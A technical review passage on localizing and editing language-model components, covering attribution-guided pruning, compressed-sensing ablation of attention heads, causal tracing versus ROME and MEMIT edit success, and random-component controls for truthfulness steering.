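Unlike Shah and colleagues, they compared edits chosen from different scores, including LRP, the gradient and Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input and ignores the output. LRP gave the best corrections. It had also done best on a separate test, in which the researchers pruned as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. So the scores that better identified what a task needs also led to better edits, which is some support for the view that attribution quality matters. But when the researchers removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B to shrink it, Wanda did slightly better than LRP, with a perplexity of 6.94 against 7.14.

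The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because Hatefi and colleagues plotted the change on the same 93 prompts they had chosen for producing replies that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. Replies selected for being extreme will tend to be milder after almost any disturbance to the model, so random pruning might have lowered the average too. This effect could account for part of the fall in toxicity, but not for why LRP beat the other scoring methods on the same prompts.

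Stable perplexity is also weak evidence that a model's other abilities are intact. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Pruning by each component's importance to the final answer token severely reduced their reasoning accuracy but barely changed perplexity. This happened because the score for the answer token saturates in these models, which makes it a poor guide to what the reasoning needs. The paper also found that the effects of single neurons cancel out, so one can't localize importance to groups of fewer than about 100 neurons. If that holds more widely, edits as small as three filters may not be possible in such models.

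An editor can also search for the right set of components directly, without scoring each one first. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 12 of the connections between its components cut. The average toxicity of its replies to toxic prompts fell from 0.458 to 0.328, and on the worst prompts from 0.944 to 0.567. They point out that many methods look for a set of connections that is sufficient for a behaviour, such as one complete route through the network. Removing the behaviour requires cutting every route. A search over whole sets can take account of this, but additive scores can't represent it exactly.

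There is also evidence that useful edits don't require very accurate attributions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) ranks weights with an adapted version of SNIP, a pruning criterion that multiplies each weight by its gradient, and excludes any weight that suppresses harmful output. Removing a compact set of the remaining weights reduced harmful responses and largely preserved other abilities, even closely related ones. SNIP is close to gradient-times-parameter, whose predictions on the ResNet-50 had a correlation of only 0.17 with the measured margins. The models and tasks are very different, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a ranking can be good enough to edit by even when its scores poorly predict the effects of large random ablations.

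## Ablating attention heads to remove abilities from language models

To remove an ability from a model, an editor only needs to rank the most important components correctly. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Bair, Xu and colleagues looked for the few attention heads that a language model needs to solve maths problems, write code, rhyme or swear. Like COAR, their method ablates random sets of components and fits a linear model to the results. But it scores heads by their effect on accuracy over a whole task and uses far fewer runs.

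### Finding a few heads with few measurements

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. To find those it needs for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words, the procedure is:

1. Zero the outputs of about 20 heads (2%).
2. Record the model's accuracy on 100 questions.
3. Do this 100 times with different sets, so that each head is off about twice.
4. Fit a score to each head with Lasso, a form of linear regression.
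5. Ablate the five heads with the most negative scores and test the model on the full benchmark.

With 100 results and 1,024 unknown scores, infinitely many sets of scores fit the data perfectly. Lasso chooses among them by adding a penalty. It minimises

(1/2M) Σᵢ ( yᵢ − b − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ )² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of runs, yᵢ the accuracy in run i, b a constant, Φᵢⱼ equals 1 if head j was off in run i and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the estimated change in accuracy from ablating head j. The last term charges every head in proportion to the size of its score, so a head keeps a score other than zero only if it improves the fit by more than the charge. Most heads end up at exactly zero.

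This works if only a few heads matter. There are about nine trillion ways to choose 5 heads from 1,024, but 44 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers would be enough to tell them apart. Real measurements are much less informative. Still, according to the theory of compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals that are mostly zero, the number of measurements needed grows roughly with k log(N/k), where k is the number of heads that matter and N is the total. Doubling the total number of heads therefore adds only a few runs.

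The method also assumes that the effects of the important heads are roughly additive. Bair and colleagues cite the damage from ablating the chosen heads as support. This shows that the method can localize an ability, but its accuracy as an attribution is unknown because they don't report how well the scores predict the effects of new random ablations.

### What five heads do

The researchers tested three Llama models from Meta and three Qwen models from Alibaba. The table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over three random seeds, with the intact model's score in brackets. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks. Swearing has no bracketed score because they set each intact model's count of swear words to 100.

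| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Rhyming | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 (78.5) | 11.7 (58.4) | 18.3 (65.5) | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 (65.7) | 10.4 (46.2) | 20.1 (67.3) | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 (32.9) | 6.9 (32.2) | 32.7 (41.6) | 73.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 (45.8) | 36.0 (36.0) | 30.1 (56.6) | 32.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 (82.6) | 34.9 (37.6) | 27.7 (38.9) | 61.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 (63.5) | 49.0 (53.6) | 17.4 (29.2) | 21.8 |

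Ablating the maths heads lowered the average on four general benchmarks by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Ablating five random heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by about 6 points, so the choice of heads matters. Mean ablation of the maths heads in the same model lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the damage is not specific to zeroing.

The results for language are much noisier. The swearing test has only 12 prompts, all requests for swear words, and for two of the Qwen models the standard deviation of the loss across seeds was about 30 points. The average over general benchmarks can also hide damage. With the code heads turned off, it fell by 3.7 points in Qwen-2.5-7B, but most of that drop came from HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of a passage, where accuracy fell from 80.4% to 71.3%.

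Most of these ablations weakened an ability rather than removing it. Llama-3.1-8B still solved about 38% of the GSM8K problems. The exception was code, where all three Qwen models lost more than 90% of their score.

Removing the heads should also lower accuracy on other tests of the same ability, and in Llama-3.1-8B it does. Removing heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of bare sums, by 60.2 points, and removing heads found with Arithmetic lowered GSM8K by 37.2. Removing heads found with MBPP lowered accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, by 15.9 points. Heads needed for writing at length could look like maths heads, because the model has to write out its answer on GSM8K but only picks from given options on the general benchmarks. The Arithmetic result helps to rule this out, because Arithmetic also has given options and accuracy on it fell even further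 than on GSM8K.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect does not transfer to Arithmetic. Ablating the GSM8K heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 32.9% to 10.1%, but on Arithmetic only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so the model hardly needs these heads for sums. They may instead help it copy the answer from its written reasoning, a possibility raised by *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026). Liu gave the same model its own correct reasoning and asked only for the final answer, which the model mostly produced by copying the last number. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the right answer cut accuracy from 99% to 79%, while ablating random sets of five had no effect. These may not be the heads that Bair and colleagues found, but a model can evidently fail GSM8K because it has lost the ability to copy a number.

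### How reliable the choice of heads is

Two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, account for most of the damage to maths in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating just these two lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic had identified both, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. *All for One* (2025) similarly found that a pared-down version of Llama-3-8B could lose nearly 60 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 and preserve 95% accuracy on arithmetic. Some of the remaining heads attended to one of the numbers.

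The other three of the five heads are much less certain. Bair and colleagues compared their lists with the ranking from ablating each head alone. On average, their top five contained only a third of the top five from single ablations with 100 runs, and just over half with 300 runs. For code, rhyming and swearing, four searches of Llama-3.1-8B agreed on only one head per task. This matters little to someone who just wants to do damage, but it means that the scores give little information about heads ranked below the first one or two.

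The ranking of heads can also be wrong. In one run on GSM8K, removing the top-ranked head lowered the score by 28.1 points, and removing the next four in turn lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8. If the ranking were right and the effects were additive, each drop would be no larger than the one before. Either the regression ranked some heads too low, or some heads partly compensate when others are removed.

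Compressed sensing is much faster than greedy search, but its edits can be less effective. Greedy search ablates each head in turn, keeps the most damaging one off, and repeats until it has chosen five. For Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 5,120 evaluations, against 100 to 200 for compressed sensing. Greedy search lowered GSM8K accuracy by 55.4 points, and compressed sensing lowered it by 48.4. However, for all four abilities, the compressed-sensing result in this comparison was better than the method's average over seeds, which was 40.6 points on GSM8K. On rhyming, the model lost 59.3 points with greedy search, while with compressed sensing it lost 34.5 in the comparison and 18.3 on average.

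The count of 100 to 200 also leaves out the search for good settings. The researchers tried different numbers of runs and sizes of ablation, and kept whichever setting found the heads whose ablation did the most damage. The grid they recommend as a starting point takes 1,800 evaluations, while ablating each head once takes 1,024. Ablating the five worst heads from that one-at-a-time test lowered GSM8K accuracy by 47.9 points. Compressed sensing therefore saves evaluations mainly when good settings are already known, or when the model has many more heads.

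### Heads that many tasks need

COAR-EDIT compares scores on target examples with scores on reference examples. The regression here uses only the target task, so it doesn't favour heads whose removal would spare other abilities, and it sometimes returns heads that nearly everything the model does depends on. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and filter them out before choosing the top five. This step is part of the reason performance on general benchmarks holds up, and an editor who tested only the target task wouldn't know it was needed.

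They found universal heads in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. Ablating one of them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths scores by 81.3 points, code by 63.4 and the general benchmarks by 37.9. After the ablation, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and on every MBPP task it wrote a function that checks for prime numbers. "Universal" is a slight exaggeration, since rhyming and swearing barely changed. Ablating another head in the same layer lowered maths scores almost as much but lowered MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.2 points.

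Other methods find different shared heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* identified three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belong to the circuits for all six tasks it studied, but none is on that model's list of universal heads. One, in layer 15, attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in an addition or the names in a sentence about people. Heads like this do similar work in different tasks, so it is hard to remove one ability without harming others. Translation seems to be an example. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), ablating the heads most responsible for translation also made models worse at judging whether sentences are acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions.

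Researchers can also search for heads that mainly affect one task. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ranked heads by the damage that ablating them did to the target task minus the damage to the worst-affected other task. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of question, the top five heads were cleanly specific to the target task in 13 of 18 cases. In two more they also did broader damage, and in three they failed the test. For example, ablating the heads chosen for arithmetic in a Mistral model harmed another task just as much as arithmetic.

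Even a task-specific head may not do what its name suggests. Bair and colleagues describe their task heads as necessary but not sufficient, because a model that kept them but lost most of its other heads performed poorly. Quirke tested more directly what such heads carry, using a head in a Qwen model that seemed essential for adding and subtracting clock times. If the head's activations encoded the instruction to add, copying them from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model favour the sum. This raised the log-probability of the sum by 1.21, but copying activations from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head was passing on general context. An editor who knows that a model needs a head therefore has a reason to switch it off, but still doesn't know what to replace its activations with.

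### Hazardous knowledge and model size

For AI safety, the most useful thing to remove would be dangerous knowledge. Bair and colleagues tested this on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They found no set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose ablation greatly lowered the scores. Ablating the top five heads for biology lowered the score from 72.5% to 72.0%, and the losses for chemistry and cybersecurity were about 3 points. Greedy search did no better.

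In the smaller Llama models, the scores did collapse. Ablating a single head in Llama-3.2-3B lowered its WMDP biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%, while GSM8K and HellaSwag barely moved. Bair and colleagues conclude that the model uses this head to answer questions in the multiple-choice format that WMDP and MMLU share, whatever their subject. Someone who looked only at WMDP, GSM8K and HellaSwag could easily mistake this for the removal of hazardous knowledge, which the model might still give in answer to an open question.

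They found no such head in the 8B model and suggest that larger models have more specialised heads. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) is some evidence against this. In the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, it found a few heads whose removal cut MMLU scores to the level of guessing but left scores on knowledge tests intact. However, the researchers had first stripped the model down to a minimal version. If the full model has backups for these heads, both results could be right.

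Bair and colleagues' own figures don't fit well with their broader claim that ablating five heads does more damage in larger models. On GSM8K, the 8B and 3B Llama models lost the same number of points. As a share of the starting score, the loss was 69% in the 1B model, 62% in the 3B and 52% in the 8B. The largest Qwen model lost fewer points than the smallest, and about the same share of its starting score.

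The design of the attention layers may matter more than size. All six models that Bair and colleagues tested use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Qwen models, which also use it, with three Pythia models, whose heads share no weights. Venkatesh had to ablate one head in each Qwen model, but 50 to 135 in the Pythia models, to destroy 80% of the accuracy on a set of simple facts. The two families also differ in training, and sharing may exaggerate the contrast, because ablating a shared part disables every head that uses it. Still, ablating five heads might do much less damage in a model without grouped-query attention.

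### Removing an ability and correcting one

Removing an ability is an easier test of localization to pass than correcting one. A model must get many steps right to solve a maths problem, so an editor can make it fail by breaking any of them, and every wrong answer counts as a success. A correction succeeds only if the rest of the model can produce the one right result without the ablated heads.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, tried to improve models by ablating heads. They measured the effect of ablating each head alone, took the ten whose removal helped most, tried every combination of up to three, and tested the best combination on new questions. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 13.1 points in all twelve pairings of three small models with four benchmarks, though most gains were below 3 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on Arithmetic, whereas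 ablating its five GSM8K heads had lowered its Arithmetic accuracy by more than 50 points. Nguyen et al. chose the combinations by measuring joint ablations directly, so the gains are not evidence that a sum of scores can find corrections.

Nguyen and colleagues report gains on the target task only, and their theory suggests that ablation may worsen performance on other tasks. They analyse a tiny attention model that learns two tasks sharing one input. Task A should ignore this input, and task B should multiply it by a. Training settles on multiplying it by a/2 for both tasks, which leaves each with an error of a²/4. If one head carries this compromise and nothing else, ablating it reduces the error on task A to zero but raises the error on task B to a², four times what it was. The head was the best available compromise between the two tasks, so removing it raises the error on task B by more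 than it lowers the error on task A.

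## The case that finding a fact does not show where to rewrite it

One way to make a language model say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Barcelona is to find where the model stores the old fact and change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed causal tracing to find the fact and ROME to rewrite it. A year later, Hase and colleagues tested whether finding a fact with causal tracing helps with rewriting it, and found that it hardly does.

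### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted prompt is the original prompt with noise added to its subject. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt, save its activations and record the probability it gives to "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the initial encodings of the tokens in "Space Needle". The noise is three times the normal spread of such encodings, so the model largely loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
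3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal state, at one layer and one token, to its saved value.
4. Record how much of the lost probability comes back. This is the tracing effect of that state.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. They also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, in blocks of neighbouring layers because a single layer adds too little to show up. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6.

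They concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's whole name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### ROME and MEMIT

ROME (rank-one model editing) treats an MLP layer as a lookup table. The key, k, lists how strongly the input drives each of the layer's units. The second half of the layer, a matrix W, turns the key into what the layer adds to the residual stream, Wk, called the value. ROME changes W so that the subject's key produces a new value:

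1. Run the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, and average the layer's keys at the last token of the name. The result is k*.
2. Use gradient descent to search for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer when v* replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages values that would change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

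Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The product Ŵk* is exactly v*. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, and the formula keeps these changes as small as possible over ordinary text.

None of these steps uses the location of the old fact. Step 2 searches for any value that produces the new answer when combined with what the other layers contribute. ROME therefore only needs a layer where the subject is distinguishable from other subjects and whose output later layers can use.

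Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as "The Space Needle is in Paris," and inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one on nearly every edited prompt and on 96.4% of rewordings. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits at layer 18 carried over best to rewordings. That layer is close to the ones with the largest tracing effects, and the researchers took this as confirmation that tracing had found where facts are stored.

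MEMIT, which the same group introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends ROME to edit many facts at once, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main mathematical difference is that ROME requires the new value to come out exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. It finds the change needed at the last of these layers, then updates them in order from the first. With five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the change, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on. MEMIT measures the remaining gap again after each step.

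### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results only as averages over many facts. Both averages could peak in the middle layers even if tracing a particular fact did not help with editing it.

Hase and colleagues therefore made the comparison one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it already completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT usually edit this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but for many of the facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, those facts should be harder to rewrite at layer 6.

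The researchers used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise, so going from 2% to 51% scores 0.5. They measured tracing effects as the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In regressions by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

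### Five kinds of edit

Causal tracing recovers a true answer from a damaged prompt, which is quite different from inserting a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They tested four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and ordinary training of either one layer or five, with a cap on how much any weight could change. The examples in the table use the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

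| Problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Bring out the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
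| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when the subject is noisy | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Most surprisingly, tracing added almost nothing for any of the four methods in Fact Erasure, even though knowing where a model stores a fact ought to help someone who only wants to remove it.

Tracing predicted the best place to edit most accurately on Fact Forcing, the editing problem that most resembles tracing, and only when the edit was made by training. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noise added to the subject, because varying the target answer and the direction of the change in the other problems had not improved the predictions. A plausible reason is that the noise removes information that the edit then has to supply, much as tracing does when it restores a state. Even on Fact Forcing, an editor would do better to ignore the tracing results and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

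The finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of questions, and when tracing effects were measured over ten layers instead of five. Facts may usually be spread across every layer, so the researchers also tested 74 facts whose tracing effects were large in only a few layers. For ROME, tracing still added just 0.2 points.

### Why an edit can work where the fact is not

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. This is close to Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture about the middle layers, but it undermines their use of tracing. If a fact would work equally well in any of these layers, finding the ones that hold it now is little help in deciding where to write a new one.

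It is less clear why layers should be so interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of swapping a transformer's layers as evidence that the order can change with little effect on behaviour. Hase and colleagues take the same study to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage. That would make their own explanation surprising, and they leave the question open.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more specific mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the second half of an MLP layer turns a key of 3,072 numbers into an output of 768. At least 2,304 of the key's dimensions, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the output. Keys can still differ along these dimensions from one input to the next, so they can carry information that the layer doesn't use. Now take a direction that is half ignored and half dormant:

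v = (v_ignored + v_dormant) / √2

The ignored half differs between two prompts but can't affect the output. The dormant half could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along v copies the value from one prompt to the other. The difference in the ignored half sets the size of the change, and the dormant half passes it on to the rest of the model, so the patch changes the answer through a route the model wasn't using.

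They found such a direction in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, on sentences that end in one of two names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the ignored half of the direction, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%, and patching the layer's entire key slightly increased it. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which can't have stored anything about the task.

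Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they patched facts in GPT-2 XL. They also showed that, over a wide range of the model's middle layers, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. This shows how a layer can have no effect on a fact when someone patches or ablates it, and still be a good place to write a new answer, though it doesn't prove that every ROME edit works through a dormant route.

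*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that fits this account. It tracks the words GPT-2 XL ranked highest at each layer as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, the first hint of South Africa reached the top ten words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. The edited answer evidently didn't follow the same path through the model as the original answer, though this is a single case.

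### How much there was to predict

The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at eight of the nine layers tested, all but the last. Those eight layers left very little variation for tracing or any other factor to explain.

The appendix to Hase and colleagues reports a typical error of 0.073 for the regression on layer alone. That regression explained 94.7% of the variance, which implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the other eight layers averaged around 98%, the last must have averaged close to zero to produce that spread. Almost all of the variance explained by layer therefore comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

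That difference probably has nothing to do with facts. ROME writes the new value at the last token of the subject, and only attention can carry it from there to the end of the prompt. No attention follows the final layer, so an edit at that layer has almost no way to affect the answer.

The main conclusion survives this objection, because other measures of success vary more. When the researchers scored ROME's edits on reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing results explained another 2.4 percentage points. On an average of three scores (for the edited prompt, rewordings and similar subjects), the layer explained 62% and tracing added 0.9 points. So tracing results are little help in predicting which facts will be easy to edit at a given layer. The experiment is weaker evidence that the choice of layer matters a great deal, because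 almost any layer would work for ROME.

Tracing errors may partly explain the weak relationship. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three different wordings, and the peak fell at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. If the results for a single fact depend this much on phrasing, they can't correlate strongly with anything that doesn't depend on phrasing. But these are a few hand-picked examples, and the model may actually use different layers for different wordings. Either way, a single trace would be an unreliable basis for choosing where to edit.

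### Whether better attributions would have helped

No one in this debate has shown that scores from causal tracing, a localization method, predict the results of unseen ablations. Tracing's failure to guide edits therefore doesn't directly contradict Shah and colleagues, whose claim is about attributions that do predict ablations.

In a closer test, Hase and colleagues set the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers to zero at the subject's tokens and measured how much of the right answer's probability was lost. Because they measured the effect of this ablation directly for each fact, an attribution that predicted it perfectly would have given the same numbers. Those numbers also had almost no correlation with the success of ROME's edits, whether the researchers scored the edited prompt alone or averaged all three scores.

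This is good evidence against using ablation effects to choose where to rewrite, at least for whole layers and single facts. It doesn't cover attributions for smaller components, or ones that predict the joint effect of many ablations. It also isn't evidence against edits that ablate components, because even the experiments on Fact Erasure, the problem closest to such an edit, used methods that give the weights new values.

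Hase and colleagues similarly say that tracing is about where a model carries information and editing is about where best to intervene, so answering one question needn't answer the other. They also credit tracing with some useful guidance, because it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

### Results from newer models

The researchers warned that their findings on GPT-J, a 2021 model, might not hold for larger models. Later work mostly supports those findings on individual facts, but some of it finds that tracing is useful on average.

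*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports the most direct test on newer models. It studies LLaDA and Dream, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing it from left to right. Park and Jo compared three ways of locating facts in these models: causal tracing, a gradient-based attribution, and zeroing ten neighbouring MLP layers. The three agreed closely on which layers mattered, and the correlation between tracing and zeroing was 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. They then used MEMIT to edit 500 facts at every possible block of four layers. The correlation between edit success and tracing effects was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified.

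All three localization methods agree on Dream, so a fault peculiar to tracing can't explain the mismatch between where a fact is found and where editing works. The two locations do match in LLaDA, but an editor couldn't know in advance whether they would, and Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them all.

A single layer chosen for a whole dataset seems to suit most facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) used a variant of ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, and compared the best single layer for each dataset with the best layer for each fact. In LLaMA2, on a set of questions, accuracy was 96.7% with the single layer and 96.9% with a layer chosen for each fact. The largest gaps were 6 to 8 points, on a dataset of biographies. Locating individual facts could improve the edits by at most these gaps, and probably by less, because the best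 result from dozens of attempts at each fact is partly due to luck.

Datta and colleagues also propose a way to find a good layer without making any edits. For each layer, they calculate the gradient of the model's error on the old answer and the gradient of its error on the new one, multiply the two together and add up the results over a sample of facts:

score of layer L = Σ g_L(old answer) · g_L(new answer)

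The edit is made at the layer with the highest score. Unlike causal tracing, this score takes the new answer into account, so it measures something about the edit and not only about the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, choosing the layer this way gave better overall results than causal tracing in eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and editing method, though the average gain was only about 2%. With Gemma3, the gain in accuracy on the edited prompts reached 19% on the biographies. Tracing still did better than choosing layers at random.

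Other studies find more use for tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that take both speech and text, layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) tested ways to make models that handle images and text forget particular people. Training only the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects was the one option that removed much of the target knowledge and kept most of the rest. But attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, and training those removed hardly anything, so someone relying on tracing alone could easily have picked the wrong part of the model.

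In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), using tracing to choose which layers to edit gave a small advantage. With Gemma3, editing the traced layers had a success rate of 95.2%, compared with 94.8% for editing the last three layers. The traced layers scored higher on a harder test of whether edits generalise (75.0% against 70.9%) but lower on a matching test of whether edits spare other knowledge (17.4% against 19.8%).

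These positive results compare layers or groups of layers by their averages, as Meng and colleagues did, so they don't conflict with the finding that tracing a particular fact is little help in editing it. Most researchers now use averages from tracing too. *Moir* (2026), for instance, edits the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect in each model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) started from tracing in Gemma-2-2B, but also tested eight candidate ranges of layers on 1,000 facts.

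Localization might still help if it found the weights that really store a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided having to find them by choosing the location in advance. They trained models on invented personal details and let each group of details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of a reserved set of weights. A simple unlearning method applied to exactly those weights erased the details and made them hard to recover. Existing unlearning methods, which weren't given the location, mostly missed those weights. But ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a chosen set of weights, so most models may have no such precise location to find.

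## Edits at randomly chosen components

Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a fact shows which layer to edit. A simpler test is a random control, which makes the same edit at randomly chosen components. Wang and Veitch ran this test on truthfulness, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran it on forgetting in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. In both studies, when training could set the new values, editing random components worked about as well as editing the ones localization had identified.

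### Steering sixteen heads towards the truth

Wang and Veitch started from inference-time intervention (ITI), an existing method that seemed to show that a language model represents truthfulness in a few attention heads. They replicated it on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions:

1. Run the model on questions with true and with false answers, and save every head's output at the last token.
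2. Train a true-or-false classifier, or probe, on each head's output, and keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output on false answers from the average on true ones. Scale the resulting direction by how much the head's output normally varies along it.
4. Add a multiple of this vector to the head's output at every token while the model writes its answer.

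One judge model scored the answers for truthfulness and another for how informative they were. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two scores because a model could avoid all falsehoods by saying nothing of substance.

The random control used 16 heads drawn at random, with steering vectors computed in the same way and a range of strengths, and was repeated 16 times. Steering the heads with the best probes worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

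That result is weaker evidence that the chosen heads are special than it appears, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors. In a head where true and false answers produce similar outputs, the difference between their average outputs is mostly noise, so the vector will be poor even if a better one would have worked there.

### The best edit at each location

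To separate the head from the quality of the vector, Wang and Veitch used training to look for the best edit at each location. They paired true and false answers to the same question and minimised

( log [π(true) / π₀(true)] − log [π(false) / π₀(false)] − 1/(2τ) )²

where π is the edited model's probability for an answer, π₀ is the original model's, and τ is a setting. Training makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one until the gain reaches 1/(2τ), and then stops pushing, which limits the effect on everything else.

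The next problem was to confine the training to chosen heads. Side by side, the matrices of a layer's heads (W₁ to W_H) form one large matrix W, which acts on all their outputs, o. A common way to train such a matrix cheaply is to add a product of two vectors, baᵀ, so that the layer adds an extra ⟨a, o⟩b. Here a determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input, and b is what it adds. But b is a vector in the residual stream and doesn't belong to any particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced b with Wb, which splits into one term per head:

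extra output = ⟨a, o⟩ (W₁b₁ + … + W_H b_H)

Now b_h acts like a steering vector for head h, and fixing b_h at zero for every head except the chosen ones confines the edit to those heads.

This restricts only what the edit writes. The vector a still covers all 32 heads in the layer, so the strength of an edit "at" one head can depend on the outputs of the other 31. An edit at a random head can therefore use more information than the description suggests.

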